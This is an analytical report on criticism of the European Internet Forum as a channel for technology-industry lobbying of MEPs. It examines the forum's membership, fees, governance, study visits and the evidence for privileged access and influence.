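# Criticism of the European Internet Forum as a lobbying channel for Big Tech

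## What the European Internet Forum is and who criticises it

The European Internet Forum (EIF) is a non-profit association in Brussels where Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) meet companies and other organisations with a stake in digital policy. Companies pay to be members, while MEPs join for free. Transparency campaigners regard the EIF as a lobbying channel for the technology industry because its paying members include Microsoft, Vodafone and Qualcomm, and MEPs amend and adopt laws that bind these companies. The EIF describes itself as a neutral platform, led by MEPs, that takes no positions of its own.

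### How an MEP shapes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, can each amend the proposal, and it becomes law once both accept the same text. Parliament has 720 members, but few of them work closely on any one proposal. The proposal goes first to the committee that handles the subject, which picks one of its members as rapporteur to draft Parliament's position and lead the negotiations. The other political groups each appoint a "shadow" to follow the proposal and bargain over compromises. Committee members can also propose amendments, and a changed definition may decide whether the law covers a company. By the time all 720 members vote, the committee has usually settled most of the text.

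A company that wants a clause changed therefore needs to convince perhaps a dozen people, preferably early. MEPs have reason to listen, because their staffs are small, the laws are technical, and many of the people who know how a mobile network or a payment system works are employed by the firms concerned. Meeting several MEPs together also saves lobbyists time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobbying under the radar continues* (2015) quotes a lobbyist who liked cross-party forums because "we can hit a whole group at once with our arguments".

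Several of the EIF's present members have held these posts. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian conservative, led the Industry Committee's work on the AI Act, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Eva Maydell*. Brando Benifei was one of Parliament's two lead rapporteurs on the same law. Christel Schaldemose was rapporteur on the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and Andreas Schwab was rapporteur on the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest of them. Their membership is no evidence that anyone's arguments persuaded them, but it does explain why companies would pay to take part.

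### What counts as lobbying

The EU officially calls lobbying "interest representation". A 2021 agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission applies the term to activities that aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, and its examples include organising meetings, conferences and events. The Commission's earlier definition, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *MEP-Industry fora* (2009) quoted, similarly covered activities "with the objective of influencing" policy and decisions. Both definitions depend on the activity's aim. An association without positions can still host people who have come to promote their own, so even complete neutrality on the EIF's part would not settle whether lobbying takes place at its events.

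Politicians familiar with such forums disagree about whether they are a form of lobbying. On 2 September 2009 the EIF and two similar bodies, one for the car industry and one for financial services, held a joint relaunch in Parliament with José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission. In its account of the event, the European Internet Forum (2009) wrote that these forums "do not advocate a specific point of view". Barroso told a web TV channel run by Corporate Europe Observatory that they "represent important European economic interests". Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative who co-chaired the car forum and also belonged to the EIF, denied that the car forum was a lobbying vehicle. Wolf Klinz, the German Liberal who co-chaired the financial forum, was willing to call its discussions "broad lobbying" if the phrase carried no stigma, and added that MEPs defended their own interests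 as legislators there. Mario David, a vice-president of the centre-right European People's Party, agreed that forums were used for lobbying and thought them more transparent than ordinary lobbying.

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that seek to influence its institutions, with their declared budgets and clients. It grew out of a voluntary register that the Commission opened in 2008. Organisations must now register to get some kinds of access, such as a pass to Parliament's buildings, and by June 2025 the register held over 14,000 of them, according to *MEP-led lobby organisations* (Schmoland, 2025). In 2009 Corporate Europe Observatory could find none of the MEP forums in the Commission's register, but by October 2015 the European Internet Forum had an entry. According to its membership page, the forum also requires companies and associations to register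 before they apply to join. Nobody disputes that the paying members lobby in general, so the argument is over whether they do so at the forum.

### From foundation to forum

Lewell (2000), in *Euro MPs Create e-Policy Think Tank*, reported on 21 February 2000 that more than fifty MEPs were about to launch a "European Internet Foundation", funded by a small group of Europe's leading internet companies. The foundation would take no positions on specific issues, and any MEP could join. It promised to open EU policy-making to people outside the established circles. A visiting delegation from the US Congressional Internet Caucus was to debate with MEPs at the launch. The association legally came into existence on 28 March 2000, according to *European Internet Forum*, its entry in the Belgian business directory Companyweb.

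The European Internet Forum's *Political Leadership for Digital Society* names three MEPs from different political groups as the forum's founders: James Elles, a British Conservative; Erika Mann, a German Social Democrat; and Elly Plooij-van Gorsel, a Dutch Liberal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobbying under the radar* (2011) instead says that Peter Linton, a senior consultant at the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, set up the EIF, citing his profile on the firm's website. Both accounts may be true, since the MEPs could have been the legal founders while Linton organised the forum in practice. *Overview of European Parliament Forums* (2007), by the Association of Accredited Lobbyists to the European Parliament (AALEP), recorded that Burson-Marsteller was running the EIF's secretariat in October 2007 and gave a Burson-Marsteller contact address. AALEP is itself a lobbyists' body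 and had no objection to consultancies as such.

The foundation became the European Internet Forum in 2014. Its mission is now to support "European political leadership" on digital policy and to help MEPs keep that policy fit for the digital age. It still says that it takes no position and represents no specific interest. It works mainly through study visits and debates, many of them over breakfast in Parliament's buildings, and an MEP leads each activity. Its debates can coincide with work on related legislation. On 15 April 2026, while Parliament was negotiating over the digital euro, the European Internet Forum (2026) brought together a Commission official working on the currency, the chief executive of the European payments firm EPI Company, and others to discuss it.

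### Who belongs

The EIF has three classes of member. Business Members are companies with a wide presence in Europe, which the bylaws define as economic activity in at least three EU countries. Associate Members are trade associations, non-governmental organisations, universities and similar bodies, which pay a lower fee. Political Members are sitting MEPs, who pay nothing and lose their membership when they leave Parliament.

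Under the bylaws of the European Internet Forum (EIF), law firms and lobbying consultancies cannot, in principle, join for themselves, but a member company may send its consultant to represent it under the company's name. Former MEPs who belonged to the EIF may keep attending events on request. If one of them goes to work with an organisation that could be expected to join, they must make "reasonable efforts" to bring it in. A critic could fairly cite that clause, since it gives former lawmakers a part in recruiting paying members.

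Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, chairs the EIF's Steering Committee, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, is vice-chair. Kaljurand is also vice-chair of Parliament's civil liberties committee, as the European Parliament's *Marina Kaljurand* page shows. The current list in the European Internet Forum's *Members of European Parliament (MEPs)* has 56 names, about one MEP in thirteen:

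| Political group | EIF members |
|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 22 |
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 16 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 5 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE, far right) | 1 |

Four of the 56 MEPs on the list are vice-presidents of Parliament. No member of the Left group is on it. The number of MEPs has hardly changed in two decades, as the list AALEP printed in 2007 had 58. Four people appear on both lists: Pilar del Castillo, Angelika Niebler, Inese Vaidere and Roberts Zīle.

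In 2007, AALEP listed 36 companies and 44 associates, most of them trade associations, as paying members of the European Internet Forum (EIF). The total is now over 100 organisations. The EIF's *The driving forces behind our Forum*, a page on its governing bodies, names seven companies: Qualcomm, Orange, Vodafone, Cisco, InterDigital, Microsoft and Telefónica. It also names Creative Commons, which promotes open licences, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, so not all paying members are large companies. The EIF's *Business membership candidates* lists an Amazon executive as a candidate for a board seat in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory named Google, Facebook and Apple among the forum's corporate backers in 2015. OpenAI reportedly joined in 2025, but the evidence is a repost of the EIF's social media, which is weaker than a membership list.

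### The critics

Nearly all the detailed criticism of the EIF comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that has worked in Brussels since 1997 to expose corporate influence on EU policy. The group had 13 staff in 2021 and a budget of about €807,000 in 2019, and most of its money comes from private foundations.

LobbyControl, based in Cologne, campaigns for tighter lobbying rules in Germany and the EU and is funded mainly by donations and supporters' contributions. It has long worked with Corporate Europe Observatory. Both groups helped organise the 2006 Worst EU Lobby Awards, which included a "Worst Privileged Access" prize for an EU institution or official who listened too readily to one side.

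Transparency International EU is the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. It uses the Transparency Register and MEPs' declarations to track who meets whom. Its funders include foundations and the European Commission.

All three want stricter rules, which may influence their criticism. But the bluntest statement about the EIF comes from a lobbyists' group, AALEP, which wrote in 2007 that Microsoft and other software and telecom companies had used it as a "lobbying vehicle". AALEP's summary cites no law or amendment to support this, though it does cite a specific directive on money laundering for the financial services forum. Opponents of software patents also complained about the EIF, and SourceWatch's *European Internet Foundation*, an undated wiki page, links to some of their reports.

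Corporate Europe Observatory has criticised the EIF by name in 2009, 2011 and 2015, each time as one of several MEP-industry forums, its term for cross-party groups that bring MEPs together with business representatives outside Parliament's official structures. Its 2009 complaints about the EIF concerned money and the role of Burson-Marsteller. In May 2011 it published a survey of 15 such forums. The accompanying press release, *Under the radar lobbying must be tackled*, charged that many of them gave industry "privileged access and influence over policy issues" and described the EIF in a note as the creation of a lobbyist. In 2015 it wrote that the EIF had facilitated the "undue influence of digital industry giants", though its table of 19 forums that year rated the EIF's disclosure "moderate", the best rating any forum received.

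The general charge against such forums is better documented than the charge against the EIF. In 2011, Corporate Europe Observatory set out three cases, none involving the EIF, in which an MEP's text resembled what industry had asked for. The texts concerned vehicle efficiency, money laundering and an EU-US summit. The cases involved the car forum, the financial services forum and the Transatlantic Policy Network, a business and politics group that Elles also founded.

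Other publications in this dispute do not name the EIF, or name it without criticism. *European Parliament asked to examine lobbying practices* (Donnelly, 2006) covers Corporate Europe Observatory's early call for common rules on official and unofficial groups of MEPs, but names no forum. The Observatory and LobbyControl published a much-cited report on technology lobbying in August 2021 that does not mention the EIF. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* lists the EIF only as one of the 236 affiliations that 20 large companies had declared in the Transparency Register.

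A 2025 article by Schmoland for Transparency International EU criticises two other bodies, the Kangaroo Group and SME Europe, as "MEP-led lobby groups". Schmoland uses that label only for separate Belgian legal entities that appear in the Transparency Register, have held lobby meetings in their own name and have sitting MEPs on their executive or governing boards. The EIF is a Belgian association and has been in the register, but its statutes exclude MEPs from its Governing Board, so it formally falls outside the definition.

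## Privileged access: what companies get for their membership fees

Critics say that companies in the EIF have privileged access to lawmakers, meaning contact that is easier, more frequent or better placed than others with a stake in the same law can obtain. They argue that companies pay to join and that membership brings them into repeated contact with MEPs who work on digital laws, while consumer groups, trade unions and small firms affected by those laws get less contact.

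Access alone doesn't prove influence, since an MEP could hear Microsoft's view repeatedly at breakfasts and still vote against it. To show influence, a critic would have to find an amendment, report or vote that changed because of what a company told an MEP. To attribute that change to the EIF, the critic would also have to show that the conversation happened through the forum, because large companies also lobby MEPs directly.

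### Corporate Europe Observatory's case

The 2009 Corporate Europe Observatory article on the relaunch with Barroso dealt mostly with secrecy over funding, but it also described how MEP-industry forums work. They hold conferences and "lunch debates" and invite business people to speak about issues that MEPs, the Council or the Commission regulate. In a brochure for the event, the EIF described its mission as supporting MEPs "in their efforts to shape policy and regulation". Barroso defended the forums by saying that politicians have a duty to listen to the sectors that create jobs. That is a good reason for MEPs to hear from companies, but it doesn't establish whether other groups get the same hearing.

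In its 2011 survey, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that NGOs, trade unions and consumer groups were "largely excluded". Rail Forum Europe, for example, listed only MEPs and corporate partners as members, and the European Forum for Manufacturing invited unions to events only "where appropriate". None of the examples was about the EIF. The accompanying article contained nothing specific about the EIF beyond its account of who founded it.

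A 2015 article by Corporate Europe Observatory listed Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone, Nokia and Disney among the EIF's corporate backers, along with Google, Facebook and Apple. It rated the EIF and eight other forums "moderate" for disclosure. Most of the remaining ten withheld members' names, financial information or both. The article also profiled forums active in energy, finance and trade. One of these, Knowledge for Innovation, advertised "direct access to key MEPs" as a benefit of joining. The article quoted no such promise from the EIF, so the EIF's own fees and events are a better test of the claim that membership buys access.

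### Fees and budget

In 2009 Corporate Europe Observatory estimated the EIF's yearly budget at "well above" €400,000. A footnote based this on 37 business members paying €10,000 each and 46 associate members paying between €500 and €2,000 each. Those fees total €393,000 to €462,000, so the estimate is plausible, but "well above" is fair only near the top of that range. Companies contributed €370,000, at least four-fifths of the total.

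Estimated the same way, the financial services forum's income that year was about €440,000. The car forum said its budget was below €100,000. The EIF was therefore among the better-funded forums.

Its fees for companies have hardly risen since. The bylaws of the European Internet Forum set these rates for 2026:

| Member | Fee in 2009 | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company, standard rate | €10,000 | €11,000 |
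| Small or medium-sized company | no separate rate given | €2,200 |
| Associate with corporate members | €500 to €2,000 | €2,200 |
| Associate without corporate members | €500 to €2,000 | €550 |

The forum's current budget is harder to establish. Its statutes, bylaws and membership page give no total, and Companyweb lists no financial statements filed by the association. The figures must exist, since the statutes require the board to present audited accounts to the members every year. If the 2009 membership paid 2026 rates, fees would bring in between €432,300 and €508,200. Today's total could be higher because the membership has grown, but an unknown number of members pay the reduced rates.

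The European Internet Forum calls this fee structure "inclusive and transparent". The prices do support "inclusive", since a consumer group without corporate members pays a twentieth of what Microsoft pays. But the three-country rule for companies is another barrier. A small firm that sells only in Portugal could not join as a Business Member and would have to rely on a trade association to represent it.

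### What members get

The European Internet Forum held 21 debates in 2022 and 19 in 2023, so the standard company fee works out at roughly €550 per debate. Members also get receptions and study visits, including a 2023 reception with Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission. The forum usually invites MEPs, its members and "friends", its word for the officials, regulators, academics and think-tank staff who come as guests.

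Members who help prepare a debate have closer contact with MEPs than those who only attend. Under the bylaws, any member can join the organising committee for a debate, which should start with a planning call with the lead MEP at least four weeks before the event. One member organisation supplies a coordinator, who deals with the MEP on the committee's behalf and drafts the introduction. Other members propose speakers. The forum recommends no more than three guest speakers for a 90-minute debate, so a company whose proposal succeeds has filled a third of the panel. The MEP has the final decision, but the lobbyists on the committee still work with a legislator on a subject they lobby about.

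Companies with a seat on the board get further access to MEPs through the Steering Committee. Up to eight company representatives can sit on the board, and all board members also belong to the committee, according to the European Internet Forum's account of its governing bodies. Up to 15 MEPs sit on the same committee, which met five times in 2022.

Members can also publish position papers on the EIF's website. One organisation, identified there only as EPC, welcomed the Commission's proposal to restrain "digital gatekeeping platforms", evidently the future Digital Markets Act, and linked to the amendments it wanted. The EIF thus gave EPC space to try to influence a law. But EPC supported tighter rules for the largest platforms, so Big Tech is not the only interest that can publish on the site.

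The EIF's contacts include MEPs at the centre of digital legislation. It filmed an interview about the AI Act with Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's co-rapporteur on that law with Benifei. It also interviewed Pilar del Castillo about the data economy soon after the Industry Committee had made her rapporteur on the Data Act, which governs who may use the data that connected products generate. These interviews are public and the MEPs do the talking, so they are weak evidence that companies got anything. Stronger evidence is that del Castillo chaired the EIF while rapporteur, so member companies had regular business with the person drafting Parliament's position on a law that affected many of them.

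A debate on 7 February 2017 is better evidence of access to MEPs on a pending law. The Commission had proposed new copyright rules the previous September. According to the EIF's own description, Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, and the forum then invited companies that create and distribute content, and the speakers set out their business priorities and what they needed from the new rules. Nearly a year later, the EIF held another copyright debate, co-hosted by Benifei, and this time academics and libraries spoke as well as publishers.

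### Study visits and who pays for them

The EIF also takes MEPs to meet companies. From 18 to 21 July 2016, 15 MEPs toured Silicon Valley with the EIF and EU40, a network of young MEPs. They visited Intel, Cisco, eBay and Apple on the first day, Facebook, SAP and Samsung on the second, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nokia on the third, and Yelp and Uber on the last. The hosts included six of the eight backers that Corporate Europe Observatory had named nine months earlier.

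Any tour of Silicon Valley would probably include most of these companies. This one was the initiative of Lambert van Nistelrooij, the Dutch MEP who led it, according to the European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), an EU body whose digital arm received the delegation at its San Francisco hub. The MEPs also went to Stanford University and met Allied for Startups, an association for young companies. But the itinerary that the EIF published for the four-day trip includes no consumer, privacy or labour organisation, so the MEPs learned about the digital economy almost entirely from people who wanted it to grow.

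In May 2023 five MEPs spent four days in Israel with the European Internet Forum (EIF) to see what the forum called the country's "thriving innovation ecosystem". The EIF also lists an earlier visit to Israel and one to New York. In its notices for the Silicon Valley tour and the 2023 Israel visit, the EIF names the MEPs who took part but does not mention who paid for their flights and hotels.

Since 2013 MEPs have had to declare any event for which a third party pays their travel, accommodation or subsistence, as Transparency International EU's *The Freebie Files* explains. The declaration must name the third party and give the type of expense, the venue and the dates (Transparency International EU, 2023). MEPs must submit it by the end of the month after the event. Some events are exempt, for instance when the MEP's own party pays.

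Under its current bylaws, the EIF does not pay for MEPs' flights or hotels unless its board approves an exception, and it suggests that they use Parliament's own budget for additional travel. It may pay for meals, group transport and entrance tickets, and it promises to tell MEPs when the value exceeds €150 so that they can disclose it. These rules limit gifts from industry but do less to limit companies' access to MEPs, because an MEP who follows the forum's suggestion uses public money to travel to a programme of meetings with companies.

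The yearly visit to the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona is better documented. GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide, created and hosts the trade fair, according to MWC Barcelona. Documents that MEPs filed with Parliament show that the EIF and GSMA work closely together on the visit. In a letter about the 2023 fair, Daniel Pataki, then GSMA's head for Europe, invited an MEP to GSMA's own programme for ministers and said the EIF's secretariat would send a separate invitation to a joint roundtable and a tour for MEPs. The joint EIF and GSMA programme for that visit lists four EIF staff and three from GSMA, including a senior manager for spectrum, the radio frequencies that operators need governments to allocate.

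In a joint invitation, Gibellini of the EIF and Pataki of GSMA told MEPs that the organisers would not cover travel or accommodation, and that GSMA would provide passes to the fair. An MEP attached this letter to a declaration, which may mean that someone else paid for part of the trip or merely that the MEP was being careful.

Five MEPs made the visit in March 2026: Matthias Ecke, Michał Kobosko, Ondřej Krutílek, del Castillo and Benifei. The European Internet Forum held a reception on the eve of the fair where its members and GSMA's could "connect and hear EU lawmakers' insights". The main subject was the Digital Networks Act, an overhaul of EU telecoms law. Del Castillo and GSMA's head for Europe opened the event, a senior Commission official gave the keynote speech, and the MEPs present commented before networking drinks. The programme listed no speaker from a consumer group. This is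 the clearest example among the EIF's recent events of what critics mean by privileged access, because the guests were paying members of two organisations and the law under discussion would regulate many of them.

Afterwards the European Internet Forum thanked GSMA for its "collaboration and hospitality in making this visit possible". This is awkward for a forum that says it accepts no sponsorship for specific activities and pays for its activities only from annual fees. In the earlier invitation GSMA supplied the passes, so annual fees did not cover everything. The forum could answer that sponsorship means a member giving it money for an event, and that GSMA only welcomed guests to its own fair. On that narrow reading it has kept its rule. But the ban is supposed to prevent any single interest from backing an event, and in Barcelona the mobile industry's main lobby group is both partner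 and host.

### Consumer groups, unions and small firms

The claim that others get less contact with MEPs is the hardest part of the charge to test. A proper test would count how often companies and consumer groups met the same MEPs about the same law, but Corporate Europe Observatory did not count this for the EIF. The forum's record of its speakers is a partial substitute.

That record does include critics and consumers. In February 2016 a consumer watchdog took part in a debate on subscribers' right to use their online films and music in other EU countries. A passengers' federation spoke alongside Uber in a 2017 debate on urban transport. The speakers at a European Internet Forum debate on ticket resale and the Digital Services Act included officials, representatives of theatres and the French live music industry, and Claire Turnham, the founder of Victim of Viagogo, a campaign for people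 who had bought from that ticket website. An MEP at that debate would have heard a good deal about the harm online marketplaces can do.

Trade unions are much harder to find. The video of the EIF's January 2018 debate on the future of work features an MEP, a think tank president, the founder of a technology company, and representatives of the Commission and Uber. Uber's business depends on how the law classifies its drivers, so a union would have been an obvious guest. A union may have spoken without appearing in the video, but the forum's description does not mention one.

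Small firms have a better position, and the claim that the EIF shuts them out is weak. They pay a reduced fee, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance has a seat on the board, and start-ups and their associations speak at many of the debates. However, small firms may want different things from one another, and their associations can have large companies as members.

The forum's strongest reply is that membership is open. This is a fair answer to the charge that others are excluded, but a less convincing one to the charge that members have privileged access. A company with several lobbyists in Brussels can send someone to 20 debates a year and volunteer for organising committees. A consumer group whose few staff also cover food, banking and energy will probably attend less, even at a fee of €550. The EIF did not create that difference in resources, but a forum that rewards regular attendance will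 tend to reproduce it. Members clearly have easier contact than non-members with the MEPs who take part. It is less clear how much this adds for Google or Microsoft, which could get meetings with most of these MEPs anyway.

### From access to influence

The three cases of matching texts that Corporate Europe Observatory set out in 2011 are evidence of influence through forums other than the European Internet Forum. In 2011 the British MEP Martin Callanan drafted Parliament's response to proposed efficiency standards for vehicles and recommended weaker limits, as the European carmakers' association wanted. Many of the association's members also belonged to the car forum. In 2005 MEPs from the financial services forum proposed amendments to a directive on money laundering that were almost identical to drafts from a banking trade group. In 2004 Elmar Brok, a German MEP who chaired the Foreign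 Affairs Committee, appeared to have pasted the main demands of the Transatlantic Policy Network into a draft resolution on an EU-US summit.

The carmakers and the banks could have lobbied the MEPs directly, so the overlap in membership does not show that the forums were the channel. Brok's case is stronger because the demands came from the Transatlantic Policy Network itself. The EIF adopts no positions that an MEP could copy, so a researcher looking for similar evidence would have to compare its members' papers with the amendments of MEPs who had met those members at the forum.

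In 2015 Corporate Europe Observatory added a case more relevant to study visits. In May 2013 Neste Oil, a large importer of palm oil, sponsored a trip to Malaysia for MEPs from the European Energy Forum and paid for their accommodation and meals. Shortly afterwards one of the MEPs wrote a parliamentary report that favoured biofuels. The EIF's current rules would prevent a similar arrangement unless its board approved an exception to the hotel rule and the forum dropped its ban on sponsorship.

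Corporate Europe Observatory's articles of 2009, 2011 and 2015 include no comparable case for the EIF, and they name no amendment, report or vote that changed after an EIF event. The 2017 copyright debate would be a good place to look for one, because the speakers' demands and the MEPs present could be compared with the later amendments. Even if they matched closely, a company might have made the same request in a private meeting.

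## Neutral platform or voice of industry: who controls the forum

An MEP who accepts an invitation from Google knows whose arguments to expect, but may be less wary when a seemingly neutral association hosts the debate, even if technology companies paid for it. Critics of the industry call this third-party lobbying, which means advancing a company's interests through a body that appears independent of it, such as a think tank or association.

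*Platform lobbying*, an academic article on the negotiations over the Digital Services Act, divides corporate influence into five strategies: access lobbying, coalition building, stakeholder mobilisation, public relations and funding. Third-party lobbying mainly falls under the strategies that enlist other organisations. The complaint that EIF members get privileged access to MEPs is about access lobbying, which a company can do in its own name. To show that the EIF is also used for third-party lobbying, a critic would need evidence that industry controls it or that it presents industry's views as independent.

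### What *The Lobby Network* found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made third-party lobbying a central charge against the technology industry in August 2021. Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) counted 612 companies and associations lobbying on EU digital policy in *The Lobby Network*. They put the industry's lobbying spending at over €97 million a year, more than any other sector. Ten firms accounted for about a third of this: Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which each spent more than €5 million, and Apple, Huawei, Amazon, IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone.

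The paper also counts 271 European Commission meetings on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Companies and their trade associations had 202, while NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions had 52. This is good evidence of unequal access to the Commission, but it does not show how MEPs spend their time.

The criticism of third parties concerned 14 think tanks and policy groups with close ties to Big Tech. Together they declared lobbying budgets of €2.29 million, only part of it for digital subjects, which was little compared with what the companies spent directly. Bank and colleagues worried more about the appearance of independence. Google, for example, paid for a study by the think tank ECIPE, which estimated that the EU's planned platform rules would cost about €85 billion before the Commission had published them. In May 2021 another think tank, the European Policy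 Centre, held a discussion of the Digital Markets Act in partnership with Apple, and two of the speakers came from associations that Apple helps to fund. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could not reveal who had said what. Corporate Europe Observatory asked to attend, but the organisers refused.

The authors conceded that industry money does not always determine what a think tank publishes. Eight of the ten biggest spenders had links to the Centre on Regulation in Europe, yet they found its study of the Digital Markets Act "rather balanced". Bruegel, which also had many corporate links, had called for stricter merger controls. The authors still saw a conflict of interest in such funding, but their examples show that a critic has to look at what an organisation does as well as who pays for it.

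### How reliable the figures are, and what has changed

Bank and colleagues took their spending figures from the Transparency Register. They began with 1,277 organisations that had declared an interest in the digital economy and kept those that sold digital technology or services. They then added firms from a Forbes ranking and from the membership lists of trade associations. Organisations declare their spending as a range, and Bank and colleagues used the lower end, except in the band below €10,000, where they used the average. Their total left out 69 companies that work mainly in other industries and 84 that had no entry in the register. The total is therefore a cautious estimate if the declarations are accurate.

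Companies report their own lobbying spending and face very few checks. Their declarations often leave out lobbying of national governments on EU laws, and can be one or two years old.

The two groups have updated their 2021 figures, putting the industry's spending at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025) reported that the number of organisations grew more slowly, to 733. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that often works with the two groups. In the 2021 count, the same five had spent almost €23 million.

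LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives the most recent figures, based on register data from 11 May 2026. The 23 biggest spenders in the technology sector declare €73 million between them. This total covers only organisations with budgets of at least €1 million, so the drop from the 2025 total does not mean that spending has halved. Meta declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Qualcomm declares €4.5 million, which is €3.25 million more than in 2020. The data are still unreliable. Of the 189 declared budgets of €1 million or more, at least 16 looked implausibly high to the researchers, who also suspected some large lobby groups of underreporting.

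These totals cover the whole industry, and the EIF is a very small part of them. Its standard fee of €11,000 is about 0.25% of Qualcomm's declared budget. The biggest companies also have plenty of access of their own. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis in which Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Commission and Parliament officials than any single European company. Critics who cite €97 million or €151 million show that the industry takes Brussels seriously, but these figures are not evidence of who runs the EIF.

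### Links between the 2021 report and the EIF

*The Lobby Network* does not name the EIF, but it does name the Transatlantic Policy Network, one of the four policy groups to which the ten biggest spenders declared the most links. James Elles, a founder of both bodies, still chairs the network and sits on the EIF's Steering Committee as its only "external personality", according to the EIF. The Transatlantic Policy Network has made political demands in its own name, as in Brok's case, but the EIF makes none.

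The EIF does appear in LobbyControl's separate list of 20 companies' affiliations, which is undated but was online by May 2025. The list does not show which company declared the EIF. It also includes the news outlets Politico and Euractiv, the European Youth Forum and a round table on palm oil, so an entry shows only that a company declared some connection. Some names appear twice, so the 236 entries represent slightly fewer organisations.

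LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory wrote *Is Big Tech lobbying you?* to brief MEPs and their assistants at the start of a new parliamentary term. It names four "astroturfing" associations, which claim to represent small firms but are funded by large technology companies: SME Connect, Allied for Startups, ACT | The App Association and the European Cloud Alliance. The briefing does not warn MEPs about the EIF. That omission doesn't clear the EIF, but it does suggest that the two groups had more pressing concerns.

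Some recommendations in the 2021 report would nevertheless affect the EIF. Bank and colleagues urged policy-makers to avoid events that exclude the public, apply the Chatham House Rule or do not disclose their sponsors. Because the EIF usually restricts its invitations, an MEP who followed this advice would have to skip many of its debates or persuade it to open them. The advice on sponsors would change less, because the EIF already forbids individual members to sponsor events. However, it would need to explain GSMA's role in the Barcelona visits. They also wanted think tanks and other organisations to disclose their funding sources. The EIF publishes its rates, but to comply fully it would probably have to show how much each member pays.

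### Burson-Marsteller and the founding of the EIF

Critics who say that industry controls the EIF can point to its origins. The statutes list the three MEPs as founding members, which makes them the legal founders, but do not show whether the idea and the work came from them or from Peter Linton of Burson-Marsteller. Corporate Europe Observatory also credited Linton with setting up the Transatlantic Policy Network. Elles and Linton can each claim to have founded both organisations, so they probably worked together.

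Burson-Marsteller, a consultancy that sells lobbying services, still ran the EIF in 2009, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It had an obvious reason to favour its clients when it organised debates with MEPs. Nobody has published evidence that it did so, but an association run by such a firm had a weak claim to be independent of industry.

The arrangement has since changed. Under the European Internet Forum's current bylaws, a Director General appointed by the Board leads the staff. It is fair to criticise the EIF for the consultancy's role in 2009, but that role is weak evidence of who controls the forum today.

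### Who controls the EIF today

Four bodies share power under the statutes and bylaws of the European Internet Forum:

| Body | Who belongs | Who votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All members | All members, but MEPs have no vote on budgets and accounts | Elects the Board, amends the statutes, excludes members |
| Governing Board | Up to eight company and six associate representatives, no MEPs | All Board members | Manages the association, sets fees, appoints the Director General, writes the bylaws |
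| Steering Committee | MEPs, all Board members and invited personalities | MEPs only | Sets strategy, approves the programme, recommends new members |
| Programming Committee | All members | Nobody, as it seeks consensus | Proposes the programme of events |

The Steering Committee is the best evidence for the EIF's claim that MEPs lead it. In January 2026 the EIF listed ten MEPs on the committee, along with Elles and 13 Board members. The MEPs were in the minority, but only they could vote. Microsoft's representative, for example, can argue at a meeting for a debate on cloud computing but cannot vote for it. The chair must be one of the MEPs and has the deciding vote in a tie.

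On its website, the European Internet Forum says its Board manages "administrative matters and financial and human resources", but the statutes give the Board more power than that. The Steering Committee submits the programme of events to the Board for final approval, and the Board makes the final decision on new members. If the Board disagrees with the committee, its chair has to explain why and the committee reconsiders. The Board also has every power that the statutes do not give to another body.

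MEPs have little say over who sits on the Board. Most seats must go to candidates the companies proposed. All EIF members, including MEPs, then vote in the General Assembly, but the shortlists contain no more names than there are seats. MEPs can vote against a candidate but cannot nominate one. The EIF could reasonably answer that letting MEPs manage companies' money would create a conflict of interest of its own. That is a good reason to keep MEPs out of the accounts, but a less convincing one for giving a board with no MEPs the final say on the programme.

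The rules that protect MEPs also have a weakness. Only MEPs vote in the Steering Committee, and the lead MEP has the last word on an event's speakers, but both rules are in the bylaws, which the Board writes. On paper, the Board could change them without asking the MEPs. There is no sign that it has tried, and it would be foolish to, because companies join to meet MEPs. MEPs can resign at any time, and the statutes require the association to dissolve if fewer than three remain. The threat of leaving therefore probably protects MEPs better than the rules do.

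### Who sits on the Board

Audrey Scozzaro Ferrazzini, a senior director of government affairs at Qualcomm, chaired the Board in January 2026, according to the European Internet Forum. This may well still be the case, since Board members serve for three years and companies put forward candidates in 2024, but members can leave early. All seven companies on the Board were represented by people whose job titles refer to EU affairs, public policy, regulation or government relations.

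Apart from InterDigital, all of these companies were among the nine infrastructure firms with the largest lobbying budgets in the 2021 report. Microsoft was the only one of the five American giants on the Board. Amazon's candidate from 2024 was not on the list, and Google, Apple and Meta had no one on it. Telecoms operators and makers of network technology have more seats on the Board than online platforms, so "voice of Big Tech" is a poor description of it.

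The associate members are somewhat varied. Besides Creative Commons and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, they include ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and trade associations for commercial broadcasters and the German internet industry. None of the organisations on the list represents consumers or workers. Under the bylaws, members should seek a balance between "industry sectors and interests" when they propose candidates, but no seats are reserved for consumer or worker representatives.

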